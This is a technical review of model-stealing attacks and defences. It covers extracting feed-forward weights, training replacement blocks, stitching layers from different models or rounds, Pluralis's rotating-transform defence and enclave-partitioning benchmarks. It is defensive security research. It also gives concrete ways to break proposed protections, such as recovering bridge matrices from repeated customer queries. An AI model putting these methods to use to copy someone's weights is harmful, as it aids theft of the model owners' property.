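Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer beneath, because the network is nonlinear there. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* argues that the obstacle is more basic, since many different weights produce identical outputs. For example, if the inputs to a feed-forward layer of width 64 cover only 8 dimensions, the outputs don't depend on how the first weight matrix acts on the other 56, so 87.5% of that matrix's parameters can't be determined. Even the number of neurons is uncertain, because adding two neurons that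 cancel each other doesn't change the outputs. An attacker therefore can't copy the weights exactly, but any weights that give the right outputs will work in a surrogate, as long as it receives similar inputs.

### An isolated feed-forward block

For one kind of nonlinear block, attackers can recover the weights almost exactly if they can choose its inputs. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked the feed-forward part used in many recent language models:

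y = W_o (σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The attacker knows σ and the sizes of the matrices, can send in any vector x, and sees the whole output y.

The attacker first queries closely spaced points to estimate the second derivatives of y, which reveal the direction of each row of W_g but not its length or sign. The attacker then compares the outputs for x and −x. Half their difference doesn't depend on the signs, so the attacker can use it to fit the lengths and the other two matrices. Half their sum depends linearly on the signs, so the attacker can then find the signs by least squares.

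Shi and Fu tested six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. For 128 of the 1,024 outputs, they needed about 9.9 million queries to cover 192 of the 1,024 input coordinates, and up to 28.5 million to cover all of them. With 64-bit arithmetic, the median error was below 0.001% in all six layers. When they ran one of the layers in 16-bit arithmetic, as the model normally runs, the median error on 192 coordinates was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly.

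The 28.5 million queries recovered about 6.7 million weights, or roughly one weight for every four queries. With a linear layer of width 4,096, each query determines 4,096 weights. Nonlinearity therefore means that exact recovery takes far more queries, though it is still possible. Shi and Fu estimate that the attack would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

A public text interface doesn't give this kind of access, and Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from a model's final outputs is still an unsolved problem. An enclave that contained only a feed-forward block and accepted any vector from the ordinary processor would give an attacker this access. The method doesn't cover attention, so it wouldn't work on an enclave that contained a full transformer block.

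### Whole transformer blocks

No formula gives the weights of a full transformer block, because nonlinear functions separate its matrices and attention mixes positions. An attacker can still train a replacement block by gradient descent, minimising the squared error between its outputs and the recorded ones. The replacement approximates the original block's function, usually with different weights.

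Even a single matrix can usefully approximate several missing blocks. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed consecutive blocks from language models to make them faster and filled each gap with a matrix M fitted by least squares. Because of the residual connections, they fitted only the difference between the output X_out and the input X_in, minimising ‖X_in M − (X_out − X_in)‖², and replaced the missing blocks with x + xM.

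In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, a single matrix with 16.8 million weights replaced seven blocks with about 1.5 billion. The matrix was fitted on 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, which provided 16 times the minimum number of vectors for a linear layer. Average accuracy on nine tests of common sense and reading was 67.8% for the full model, 42.6% with the seven blocks removed and 60.0% with the matrix in their place. Accuracy was 53.9% with 11 blocks replaced, and guessing would give about 36%.

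Using 128 texts instead of 32 left accuracy at 60.0% and lowered perplexity only from 27.8 to 25.9, still well above the full model's 8.5. The main limitation was the simplicity of the replacement rather than a lack of data.

Errors in the replacement can also grow as they pass through later layers. If a block's update changes by at most λ times any change in its input, an error of size ε at the gap can grow to at most (1 + λ)^k ε after k more blocks. With λ = 0.1 and 20 blocks, that limit is nearly seven times the original error, so a close fit at the boundary doesn't guarantee good final answers.

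This problem is worse when there are several separate gaps, because each replacement after the first receives slightly wrong inputs. Methods that compress models block by block often assume that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each replacement. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) compares that assumption with a method that also measures how pairs of replacements interact. An attacker can avoid the problem by finishing with a short round of training on the surrogate's final output, which lets each replacement adjust to the others' errors.

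The recorded activations also cover only the kinds of text that passed through the model. A replacement trained on everyday English may work badly on program code, even if it fits every recorded vector closely.

### Evidence from model compression

The best evidence that attackers can train replacements this way comes from research on model compression. In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed LLM-Streamline, which removes a run of consecutive blocks and trains one small network to replace them. The loss is the mean squared error between the small network's outputs and the recorded outputs of the removed blocks. They used 30,000 texts and shrank Llama 2 7B by about a quarter.

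The table shows how much of the original model's performance remained, averaged over 12 multiple-choice tests and 3 tests in which the model writes its answer. Stability is similar to fidelity. It measures how often the smaller model and the original are both right or both wrong, with more weight on questions where the original was confident.

| What fills the gap | Multiple-choice accuracy kept | Stability | Written-answer score kept |
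|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 73.2% | 60.9% |
| Small feed-forward network | 93.1% | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| One transformer block | 91.9% | 82.7% | 77.2% |

The model kept 89% of its multiple-choice accuracy with nothing in the gap, so the 93% is weak evidence about the quality of the regression. The other two columns are better evidence, and both show a clear gain. However, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 16.5% to about 2% whatever filled the gap. Chen and colleagues report that further training gradually restores this ability.

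Good starting weights seem to matter much less when the attacker can see the activations on both sides of the removed blocks, which is important for attackers without a public checkpoint. In one side experiment, a replacement transformer block that started from random weights reached 45.1% average accuracy, and one that started as a copy of the first removed block reached 45.2%. The original model's accuracy was 49.2%.

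The researchers also compared their method with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training small matrices added to its existing layers. LoRA leaves the gap empty and trains the remaining layers to compensate. After one additional pass of training on next-word prediction, the replacement reached 46.7% accuracy and used 28 GB of GPU memory. LoRA reached 44.5% and used 56 GB, although it was trained on ten times as many texts. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) later reran LLM-Streamline on Qwen3-4B with a similar recipe, using 80% of the training budget for regression at the boundary and 20% for next-word prediction.

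An attacker will probably get worse results than these. Chen and colleagues removed the blocks whose inputs and outputs were most similar, and Yun and colleagues used the same criterion in the experiment above. These blocks are the easiest to replace, and the model's owner can withhold different ones. However, both groups wanted a small replacement, while an attacker can use one as large as the original.

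*Puzzle* (2024), from NVIDIA, applies local training to an entire large model. It trains alternatives that need less compute for each block separately, which lets many machines work in parallel, and then picks the best combination for a given speed. The compressed models kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy after training on at most 45 billion tokens. That is 0.3% of the 15 trillion used to train the original, Llama 70B, but far more than LLM-Streamline used. In this kind of compression, the alternatives are often made by trimming the original blocks, and an attacker wouldn't have those blocks. The approach also works for image generators. *NanoSD* (2026) trains 30 replacement blocks for Stable Diffusion 1.5 independently and assembles them without training the whole network again.

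Matching activations helps much less when the student has none of the original's layers. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained models with 123 million and 735 million parameters to imitate one with 3.4 billion. Some learned only from the large model's output probabilities, and others also learned to match the activations at its middle layer. With equal compute and up to 168 billion tokens, matching activations did not consistently improve benchmark results. Models that matched activations first and probabilities afterwards predicted text slightly better, with a best log-perplexity of 3.000 instead of 3.005 for the 123-million-parameter model.

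A likely reason is that the students also had to learn all the layers that use those activations. In a completion attack, the exposed layers after the gap already work with these vectors, so a replacement that closely reproduces them is useful immediately.

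## Can layers from different models or different moments be joined?

Instead of training a replacement for the missing layers, an attacker may be able to take layers that do a similar job from another model. Or the attacker may have collected every layer of the victim model, but at different times, while the owner kept changing the weights. In both cases the attacker has a full set of layers and needs to make them work together.

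Layers from separately trained networks rarely fit as they are. Suppose the fifth number in one network's activations measures how furry an object looks, while in the other network the ninetieth number does. The next layer would then receive the right information in the wrong place. Stitching corrects this with a small trained map. To stitch two networks after layer ℓ, the attacker takes the first ℓ layers of network B and the remaining layers of network A, freezes them all, and trains only the map s between them:

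S = A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ B_{≤ℓ}

The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies each activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network S minus the error of A.

### Stitched image classifiers

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching to test whether two networks represent images the same way. Lenc and Vedaldi kept the later layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced its first layers with those of other networks. Without a trained map between the two parts, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of ImageNet photos. The table shows the percentage misclassified with a map. AlexNet itself misclassified 43%.

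| Layers taken from the other network | Other network trained on ImageNet | Other network trained on photos of places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 1–2 | 46 | 47 |
| 1–3 | 46 | 50 |
| 1–4 | 46 | 54 |
| 1–5 | 50 | 65 |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable, while the fifth depended much more on the network's original task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and stitched each pair at every layer in turn. The penalty never exceeded about 3 percentage points. When they stitched an untrained network to a trained one as a control, the error was high, so the map alone could not have produced the good results.

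They also joined layers from different moments of one training run. Early layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) all worked with the later layers from epoch 80, and the results improved with more training of the early layers. Ordinary training therefore does little to stop an attacker from combining layers saved at different times.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the map reproduces the activations the later layers normally receive. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when activations from one layer of the first network entered the second at a much earlier point. They suggest that the map finds different activations that give similar answers. This is a problem for researchers who use stitching to measure similarity, but not for an attacker who only needs the answers.

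### Layers that depend on their neighbours

Stitching joins two halves that have both finished training. Retraining one half from random weights is sometimes harder, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer network to recognise 500 kinds of object, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. They then froze the first n layers, reset the rest to random weights, and retrained them on the same 645,000 or so images. This was in effect a completion attack with all the original data.

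With one or two frozen layers, the network regained its full accuracy. It did worse with three to six, especially with four or five, and almost fully recovered with seven. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned features that depend on each other in complex ways, and the upper layers could not relearn their part alone. A good solution existed, since the original upper layers would have restored full accuracy, but gradient descent didn't find it.

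When the researchers let the copied layers train too, the performance loss disappeared. An attacker with plenty of data should therefore update the exposed layers, at least when the missing layers run from the middle of the network to the end. Co-adaptation gives some protection to an owner who cuts the network in the middle, but only against attackers who keep the exposed layers frozen.

### Stitched language models

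Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models of the same family with affine maps. They trained each map to reproduce the second model's activations, without using its final output. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
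|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six combinations produced working models, but none was better than the smaller model alone. An attacker who joins the upper half of a strong victim model to the lower half of a weaker public one could therefore get the same quality or better from the public model by itself. Further training on the final output might change that, but the experiment didn't include any.

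Where the models are joined also affects performance. *KLAS* (2026) joined Llama 3.2 1B and 3B at the blocks whose next-token predictions were most alike. The combined model scored 0.645 for word overlap with reference answers, while a slightly larger one, with the join chosen only by counting layers, scored 0.631.

Stitching can also connect different architectures. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier text. Both have about 7 billion parameters, 32 blocks and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model made of Pythia's first 5 blocks followed by RWKV's last 27 answered science questions about as well as RWKV alone. No combination matched Pythia, the stronger of the two, and the combined models were much worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

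Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined independently trained models by feeding one model's final activations into the other's output layer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 of 100 exam questions correctly by itself and 68 through the output layer of Llama 3 8B. Llama answered 58 correctly by itself and only 48 through Qwen's output layer. The quality of generated text depended strongly on how similarly the two tokenizers split text.

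They also tried mapping activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and got no correct answers. They conclude that independently trained models are linearly compatible only in the last layer or two. But the paper describes sending the mapped vectors through the other model's output layer and doesn't mention running its remaining blocks first. If those blocks were skipped, failure was almost certain, and the test provides little evidence about stitching in the middle. Kotama and colleagues' working combinations suggest the conclusion is too strong.

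### When a linear map is enough

A linear map is enough to join two networks when one network's activations are a linear function of the other's, at least in the directions that affect the later layers. Separately trained classifiers of the same design nearly meet this condition. For Pythia and RWKV, an affine map predicted only about half of the variance in the other model's activations, and a nonlinear map with 268 million weights did slightly better. When RWKV came first, accuracy was 8 to 23 points lower with the affine map than with the nonlinear one, but the two maps gave similar results when Pythia came first.

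The condition holds exactly when two versions of a model differ only by an invertible matrix at the boundary. One defence against joining layers deliberately creates versions that differ in this way.

### How to make layers stop fitting

Long and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research propose a defence for models split across many machines, called Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs). The defence keeps changing the stages so an attacker who collects them at different times can't fit them together.

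Suppose one stage ends by multiplying a vector h by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying the result by U, so that together they compute hVU. The first stage generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the second. The stages then replace their weights:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

The product is unchanged, because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. The activations that pass between the stages change from hV to hVT. Both machines then delete T, and they repeat the procedure with a new matrix in every round. After t rounds,

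V_t = V T_1 T_2 … T_t and U_t = T_t⁻¹ … T_2⁻¹ T_1⁻¹ U

An attacker who combines V_s with U_t from a later round is missing the bridge matrix B = T_{s+1} … T_t, which turns V_s into V_t. If the two rounds are consecutive, B is T_t, which an honest participant in round t also receives. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two rounds before they get a stage.

Here is an example with h = (1, 1), where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. In round 1, T_1 = [0 1; 1 0] swaps the two activations. In round 2, T_2 = [0 1; −1 0] rotates them by 90 degrees.

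| Round | V | U | Activations hV | Output hVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2 0; 1 1] | [1 1; 0 1] | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| 1 | [0 2; 1 1] | [0 1; 1 1] | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | [−2 0; −1 1] | [−1 −1; 0 1] | (−3, 1) | (3, 4) |

The output is the same in every round. But if the attacker combines V from round 0 with U from round 2, the activations (3, 1) give the output (−3, −2) instead of (3, 4). The bridge matrix T_1T_2 = [−1 0; 0 1] turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1) and restores the correct output.

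In practice, Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. These matrices cause the least rounding error. In tests with two small language models, 10,000 rounds changed perplexity by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision, the machines have to keep a high-precision copy of the weights and apply the transforms to that copy.

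The defence adds little overhead. With a new transform every 30 seconds, Llama 3.2 1B ran about 3% slower, sent 0.1% more data and used 10% more GPU memory. Training took 1.6% longer and used under 1% more memory. These figures come from simulations on single machines, so delays on a real network could change them. Training also needs a compatible optimiser. The researchers used Muon because Adam, the most common choice, stores squared gradients that they could not transform correctly.

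### The role of residual connections

Residual connections in transformer blocks pass their input on unchanged. If the incoming activations are XT_a and the next stage expects XT_b, the connection would deliver activations with the wrong transformation. UPMs solve this by placing a matrix M = T_a⁻¹T_b on the connection, so that XT_aM = XT_b.

M depends on the transforms at both ends of the block. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't match a stage to one neighbour at a time and must capture all S stages within three consecutive rounds. They estimate the chance of this over N rounds as (N − 2)(3pR)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each stage. With p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, the chance after 1,000 rounds is below 10⁻²⁷, compared with near certainty for an unprotected model with the same values.

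This estimate seems far too low for a finished model, whose weights change only through the transforms. An attacker who holds the same stage in rounds s and t has both V_s and V_t. Since V_t = V_sB, the attacker can calculate B from the weights alone. This equation normally has only one solution for B, because the last matrix of a transformer block has more rows than columns. The attacker then only needs to capture each pair of neighbouring stages together once, and can capture different pairs in different rounds.

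Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance of capturing pairs in this way, but apply it only to networks without residual connections. With the same numbers, the formula gives a 0.003% chance of success after 1,000 rounds and 99.7% after 10,000. At 30 seconds per round, 10,000 rounds would take three and a half days. The researchers recommend keeping each machine at one stage, which could delay the attack. The attack would also be less exact during training, when the weights change for other reasons.

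### Finding the bridge matrix from activations

An attacker can also find the bridge matrix from activations. If the same inputs pass through the model in rounds s and t, their activations at the boundary satisfy X_t = X_sB. When X_s has full column rank, least squares recovers B exactly. In the example above, one input changed from (3, 1) to (−3, 1). If a second changed from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), the two inputs would determine all four entries of B. An attacker who knows that B is orthogonal can use the orthogonal Procrustes method, which finds the best-fitting rotation or reflection. If X_sᵀX_t has the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, then B = PQᵀ.

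Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would cost almost nothing compared with training, but consider it impractical because the same input is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. A participant could force a repeat by sending the same false activations in both rounds, but Long and colleagues argue that the network would detect this by comparing them with activations from other copies of the stage.

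Their analysis leaves out an attacker who is also a customer. This attacker could submit the same text in both rounds through the normal interface, and the activations would be genuine. Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048, so a few thousand tokens could be enough. The text would have to reach the attacker's machines in both rounds, so the attacker would have to submit it repeatedly if each stage has many copies. To prevent this, the network could refuse repeated texts.

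Identical inputs may not be necessary. An orthogonal bridge matrix preserves distances, so the activations from two rounds form the same cloud of points in different orientations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that averages and variances can't reveal the rotation if the cloud has equal variance in every direction, whereas k suitable pairs of vectors determine a rotation in k dimensions. But the cloud's shape contains more information than its averages and variances. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove that only one distance-preserving map fits unless the data distribution is symmetric, and that such symmetry is rare. Their method recovered maps between image models and between models of biological cells without any pairs. It has yet to be tested on language-model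 activations with thousands of dimensions.

### How strong is the 60% result?

Long and colleagues also tested an attacker who collects every stage, all from different rounds, and trains the mismatched model. They used Llama 3.2 1B and made every boundary between blocks inconsistent. The model's perplexity started above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least about 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. The result was similar for Meta's original weights and a version the researchers had trained themselves.

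This is an excludability ratio of 0.6, well above the 0.1 that they consider out of reach for individual attackers. The attacker needed about 80% of the compute to reach a stricter target, a perplexity of 17, which made the attack look even less attractive.

The experiment covers only one small model, and perplexity on a single collection of text is a narrow measure. Meta's original model scored roughly 19 on FineWeb, while the researchers' model reached 17 after training from scratch on only 20 billion tokens. That doesn't make it a better model overall, and two models with equal perplexity on this text may still differ in ability. The researchers' employer also builds networks of this kind and benefits if the defence holds, which is a reason to want independent attempts to break it.

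The paper's biggest weakness is its choice of attack. Each block was still intact internally, and the right matrix at each of the 15 boundaries would have restored the original model exactly. At a width of 2,048, these matrices have about 63 million entries in total, or 5% of the model's weights. The obvious attack is therefore stitching, which means freezing the blocks and training only the connecting matrices. The paper doesn't report trying this. The researchers fine-tuned the mismatched weights with default settings, except for the learning rate, which they tuned.

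Training only the matrices might fail, because with all 15 wrong at once, the error in the final output gives little indication of how to correct any one of them. No one has tried it yet, so the 60% figure describes only one generic attack. The figure would be much more convincing if serious attempts failed, whereas a success could reduce the compute needed for the attack to a small fraction of that used in training.

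## How well did enclave partitioning protect image classifiers?

Enclave partitioning is only worthwhile if keeping a small part of a model in the enclave protects the whole model. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 proposals from 2018 to 2023 for choosing that part. They set aside five that didn't suit the problem, such as systems that can't prevent theft of the model. They sorted the other ten into five groups by what the enclave holds and attacked one design from each group.

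### Five ways to divide a classifier

DarkneTZ (2020) found that deep layers, the ones closest to the output, reveal the most about which examples were in the training data, so it withholds those layers. In the benchmark, the enclave held only the last layer, which turns the final activations into class scores. For ResNet18 with 100 classes, that layer contains about 0.5% of the weights.

Serdab (2020) withholds shallow layers, the ones closest to the input, to hide a user's image from a cloud server. After several layers the activations no longer look like the image, so an untrusted processor can finish the computation. Zhang and colleagues put the first four layers in the enclave.

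Magnitude (2022) withholds individual weights instead of layers. Adding noise to a few important weights makes a network much less accurate, so the enclave holds the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values. SOTER (2022) withholds randomly chosen intermediate layers, which made up 20% of all layers in the benchmark. It also multiplies the weights of the exposed layers by a number to hide their true values.

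ShadowNet (2023) withholds only the non-linear layers, such as ReLU, which have no weights, so the missing share f is about zero. The attacker holds every trained layer, but each is disguised in a way that only the enclave is supposed to be able to reverse.

All five designs assume that the exposed part of a model reveals little more than the model's answers do. If that were true, an attacker with the exposed part would do no better than the black-box baseline. The designers' own experiments on DarkneTZ and Magnitude had supported this assumption, but their simulated attackers had no public checkpoint to start from.

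### The benchmark

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and downloads a public model with the same architecture. The attacker copies the victim's exposed weights into this surrogate and keeps the public weights for the withheld layers. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the victim model's outputs, as in Knockoff Nets.

The victim model returns only labels. The researchers checked popular Android apps for eight tasks, including face and speech recognition, and every app returned labels without probabilities. The 1% limit on queries allows fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, or at most about five per class on CIFAR-100.

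In the black-box baseline, the attacker has the same public checkpoint and queries but none of the victim model's weights, so any difference from the baseline comes from the exposed weights.

The main results cover AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (faces in four racial categories). The table shows one of these 12 cases in detail, followed by the surrogate's accuracy as a multiple of the baseline, averaged over all 12.

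| Design | Withheld | Accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Fidelity, same case | Average multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 81.6% | 95.4% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | last layer | 70.1% | 75.7% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | first four layers | 78.0% | 88.5% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 81.3% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 86.9% | 3.76 |
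| ShadowNet | non-linear layers | 78.5% | 92.4% | 4.28 |
| Black-box baseline | everything | 15.4% | 15.5% | 1.00 |

In this case, the attacker reached 15.4% accuracy with every layer withheld and 81.6% with none withheld. Against DarkneTZ, the surrogate reached 70.1%, which closed 83% of that gap. Against SOTER, which withheld a fifth of the layers, it closed 96%. The same victim model scored 79.9% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a point or two mean little.

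Because the baselines differ so much between datasets, the surrogates' progress from the baseline to the unprotected result is a better measure than the multiple. Averaged over the 12 cases, they got 79% of the way against SOTER, 85% against Magnitude, and about 90% against the other three. The published average multiple for ShadowNet seems too high, since its 12 individual results give about 4.0, not 4.28, but the lower figure is still a clear failure.

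Zhang and colleagues also tested whether images slightly altered to fool the surrogate would fool the victim model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, over 99% of the images made with surrogates built against DarkneTZ, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet did so, compared with 26% for the black-box surrogate. (The published figures for Serdab repeat its fidelity scores, apparently by mistake.) DarkneTZ lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 11 points but gave almost no protection against this attack.

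*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, adds two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, and averages the results over the resulting 20 cases. The five designs scored between 3.85 and 4.56 times the baseline, while unprotected models scored 4.57 times the baseline.

A few results look much better for the defender. With ResNet34, Magnitude held the attacker to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% on UTKFace, both about the same as the baseline. Yet on CIFAR-100, the same design and network let the attacker reach 74.7%, against 80.9% with no protection. Nothing about the datasets explains why protecting 1% of the weights should protect two of these models completely and the third hardly at all. Training may have failed for the CIFAR-10 and UTKFace surrogates. A real attacker could notice this by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the victim model's, then try again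 with other settings.

### How the attacker undid ShadowNet's disguise

The layers that ShadowNet disguises are convolutional. Each contains many filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. ShadowNet adds a random mask m to each filter w, puts the masks into the layer as extra filters, and shuffles them all. The layer ends up with 20% more filters than before. The GPU runs the input x through all of them. Because convolution is linear, the enclave can then remove the mask's contribution:

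(w + m) ∗ x − m ∗ x = w ∗ x

The same subtraction works on the weights because the attacker has both w + m and m. Suppose two exposed filters begin with (3.12, −2.41) and (3.10, −2.40). Their difference, (0.02, −0.01), is about the size of ordinary trained weights, while the masks are much larger. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every filter in a layer from every other and kept the differences with low variance, which showed that a mask had cancelled out.

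This recovers the filters but not their order. To find the order, the researchers compared each filter with those in the same layer of the public checkpoint and gave it the position of the closest match. Over 95% of the positions were correct, because fine-tuning had changed the filters only slightly. The whole procedure needs no queries, but the researchers then trained the surrogate on queries, as they did for the other designs.

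### The search for a safe amount

If withholding one layer isn't enough, an owner could withhold more. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cheapest setting of each design that was as safe as withholding everything:

C* = arg min Cost(C), subject to |A(C) − A_black| < Δ

Here C is a setting, such as "the last six layers in the enclave", A(C) is the surrogate's accuracy under that setting, A_black is the black-box baseline, and Δ is the tolerance. The cost is the share of the model's computation done inside the enclave. ShadowNet was left out because it has no setting to adjust.

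The share of computation can differ greatly from the missing share f, which counts weights. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 grid it uses each one 1,024 times, for about 75 million operations. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 455 times as many weights but needs less than half as many operations.

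The table shows the share of computation the enclave had to run when the researchers added layers to it from the output backwards, as DarkneTZ does.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
| ResNet34 | 80.01% | 100% | 100% | 37.47% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |
| VGG19 | 75.79% | 100% | 100% | 75.79% |

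In 12 of the 20 cases, the enclave had to hold the whole model to protect it. On average, it had to hold 83% of the model. The average was 82% when the enclave held the largest weights, 94% when it held layers from the input onwards, and 97% when it held random layers. At these levels, partitioning saves very little computation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation an owner must withhold varies irregularly and that no one can predict it without running the attack. For AlexNet, withholding 39.44% was enough on STL10, but the same setting on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, would have left the model open to theft. There was still some pattern, in that CIFAR-100, which has the most classes, always required withholding the whole model, while UTKFace, which has the fewest, never did.

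Some of the irregularity probably comes from the method. For the designs that withhold large weights or random layers, the researchers tried only eight settings, including 70%, 90% and 100%, so a small difference in accuracy could change the answer by 10 points or more. The target was also strict, because the surrogate's accuracy could not exceed the baseline by more than the tolerance. An owner who would accept a surrogate with 30% accuracy could withhold less.

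The researchers also say that finding the right setting by experiment would be impractical because there are so many combinations of models and datasets. But each owner has only one model to protect, and testing a setting means training a small classifier on a few hundred images, which takes little computation. The greater difficulty is that owners can test a setting only against the attacks they know about.

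### Why the exposed layers were so useful

Zhang and colleagues blame the fact that owners fine-tune the whole public model on private data before choosing which layers to withhold. Fine-tuning changes every layer, so the exposed layers contain much of what the model learned from the private data. No choice of layers after training can cleanly separate the private part from the public part.

The black-box baseline supports this explanation. It starts from the same public checkpoint and uses the same number of queries, but it reached only 15.4% in the ResNet18 example. The attack's success therefore came mostly from the victim model's own layers. The checkpoint still matters because it supplies starting weights for the missing layers, which a few hundred labels may be enough to adjust.

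This also explains why DarkneTZ held the attacker to a lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 than any of the other four designs, with all five networks, even though it withheld only the last layer. A public checkpoint usually has an output layer for different classes, so the attacker has to learn the new one from scratch, with about five labels for each of the 100 classes.

If the diagnosis is right, the owner should decide on the split before training and keep private data away from the exposed layers. An earlier design, eNNclave, does this by using unchanged public layers on the GPU and putting only the victim model's last layer in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 34% on average, so the private data needs to influence more than the last layer. Their own design, TEESlice, trains small private additions throughout the network.

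### What the attack assumed

Every victim model in the benchmark started from a public model with an architecture the attacker could also download. The results don't carry over directly to a model trained from random weights. The attacker would have no close substitute for the withheld layers, and could not use a checkpoint to restore the order of ShadowNet's filters. Exposed layers would probably still help, as they did in Gao and Zhang's attack on split learning, where the replacement started from random weights. But on CIFAR-10 that attacker had more than five times as many labelled images per class as Zhang and colleagues allowed.

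Knowing the architecture is a less important assumption, since most of these networks belong to well-known families.

The size of the models is a more serious limitation. These are image classifiers with at most 100 classes, and a few hundred labels may be much more useful for rebuilding them than for rebuilding a large language model. Zhang and colleagues tested one text model, BART, but only to evaluate TEESlice, so the benchmark provides no evidence about how well the five earlier designs would protect text models.

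The baseline also inflates the multiples. Oliynyk and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 classifiers far more accurately, which suggests that the benchmark's black-box attack was weak, even allowing for their larger number of queries. A stronger black-box attack would shrink the multiples without making any of the partitions safer, because it would only show that withholding the whole model protects it less than the benchmark suggests.

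The benchmark's simulated attacker was weaker than a real one in one respect, because it did not use the activations that cross the enclave boundary. Li and colleagues point out that someone who controls the device can record these activations and use them to recover or replace the withheld layers. Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet mask or alter the activations that leave the enclave, but DarkneTZ and Serdab don't. Serdab is especially exposed, since its withheld layers take the attacker's own image as input and pass their output to a processor the attacker can read.

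Some of the designs were built for or tested against other threats, so it is also unfair to say that all five failed at what they were made for. Li and colleagues' review lists Serdab as a way to protect a user's input from a server, which doesn't require keeping the model secret. DarkneTZ was meant to protect the model, but its designers tested it against membership inference, in which someone tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training data.

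DarkneTZ did badly on that test too. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, membership inference was right 81% of the time, compared with 83% for an unprotected model and 50% for guessing. But its approach of withholding deep layers worked against membership inference when Zhang and colleagues withheld more of them. On average, withholding 16.5% of the computation was enough to reduce the attack to guessing, while preventing theft took 82%. An enclave can therefore protect the training data but leave the model easy to copy.

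### TensorShield: choosing the layers by simulating the attack

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, repeated the attack with the same assumptions about the attacker but some different models, and replaced UTKFace with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They tested DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and ShadowNet on ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. Again, none of the four designs reliably matched the black-box baseline.

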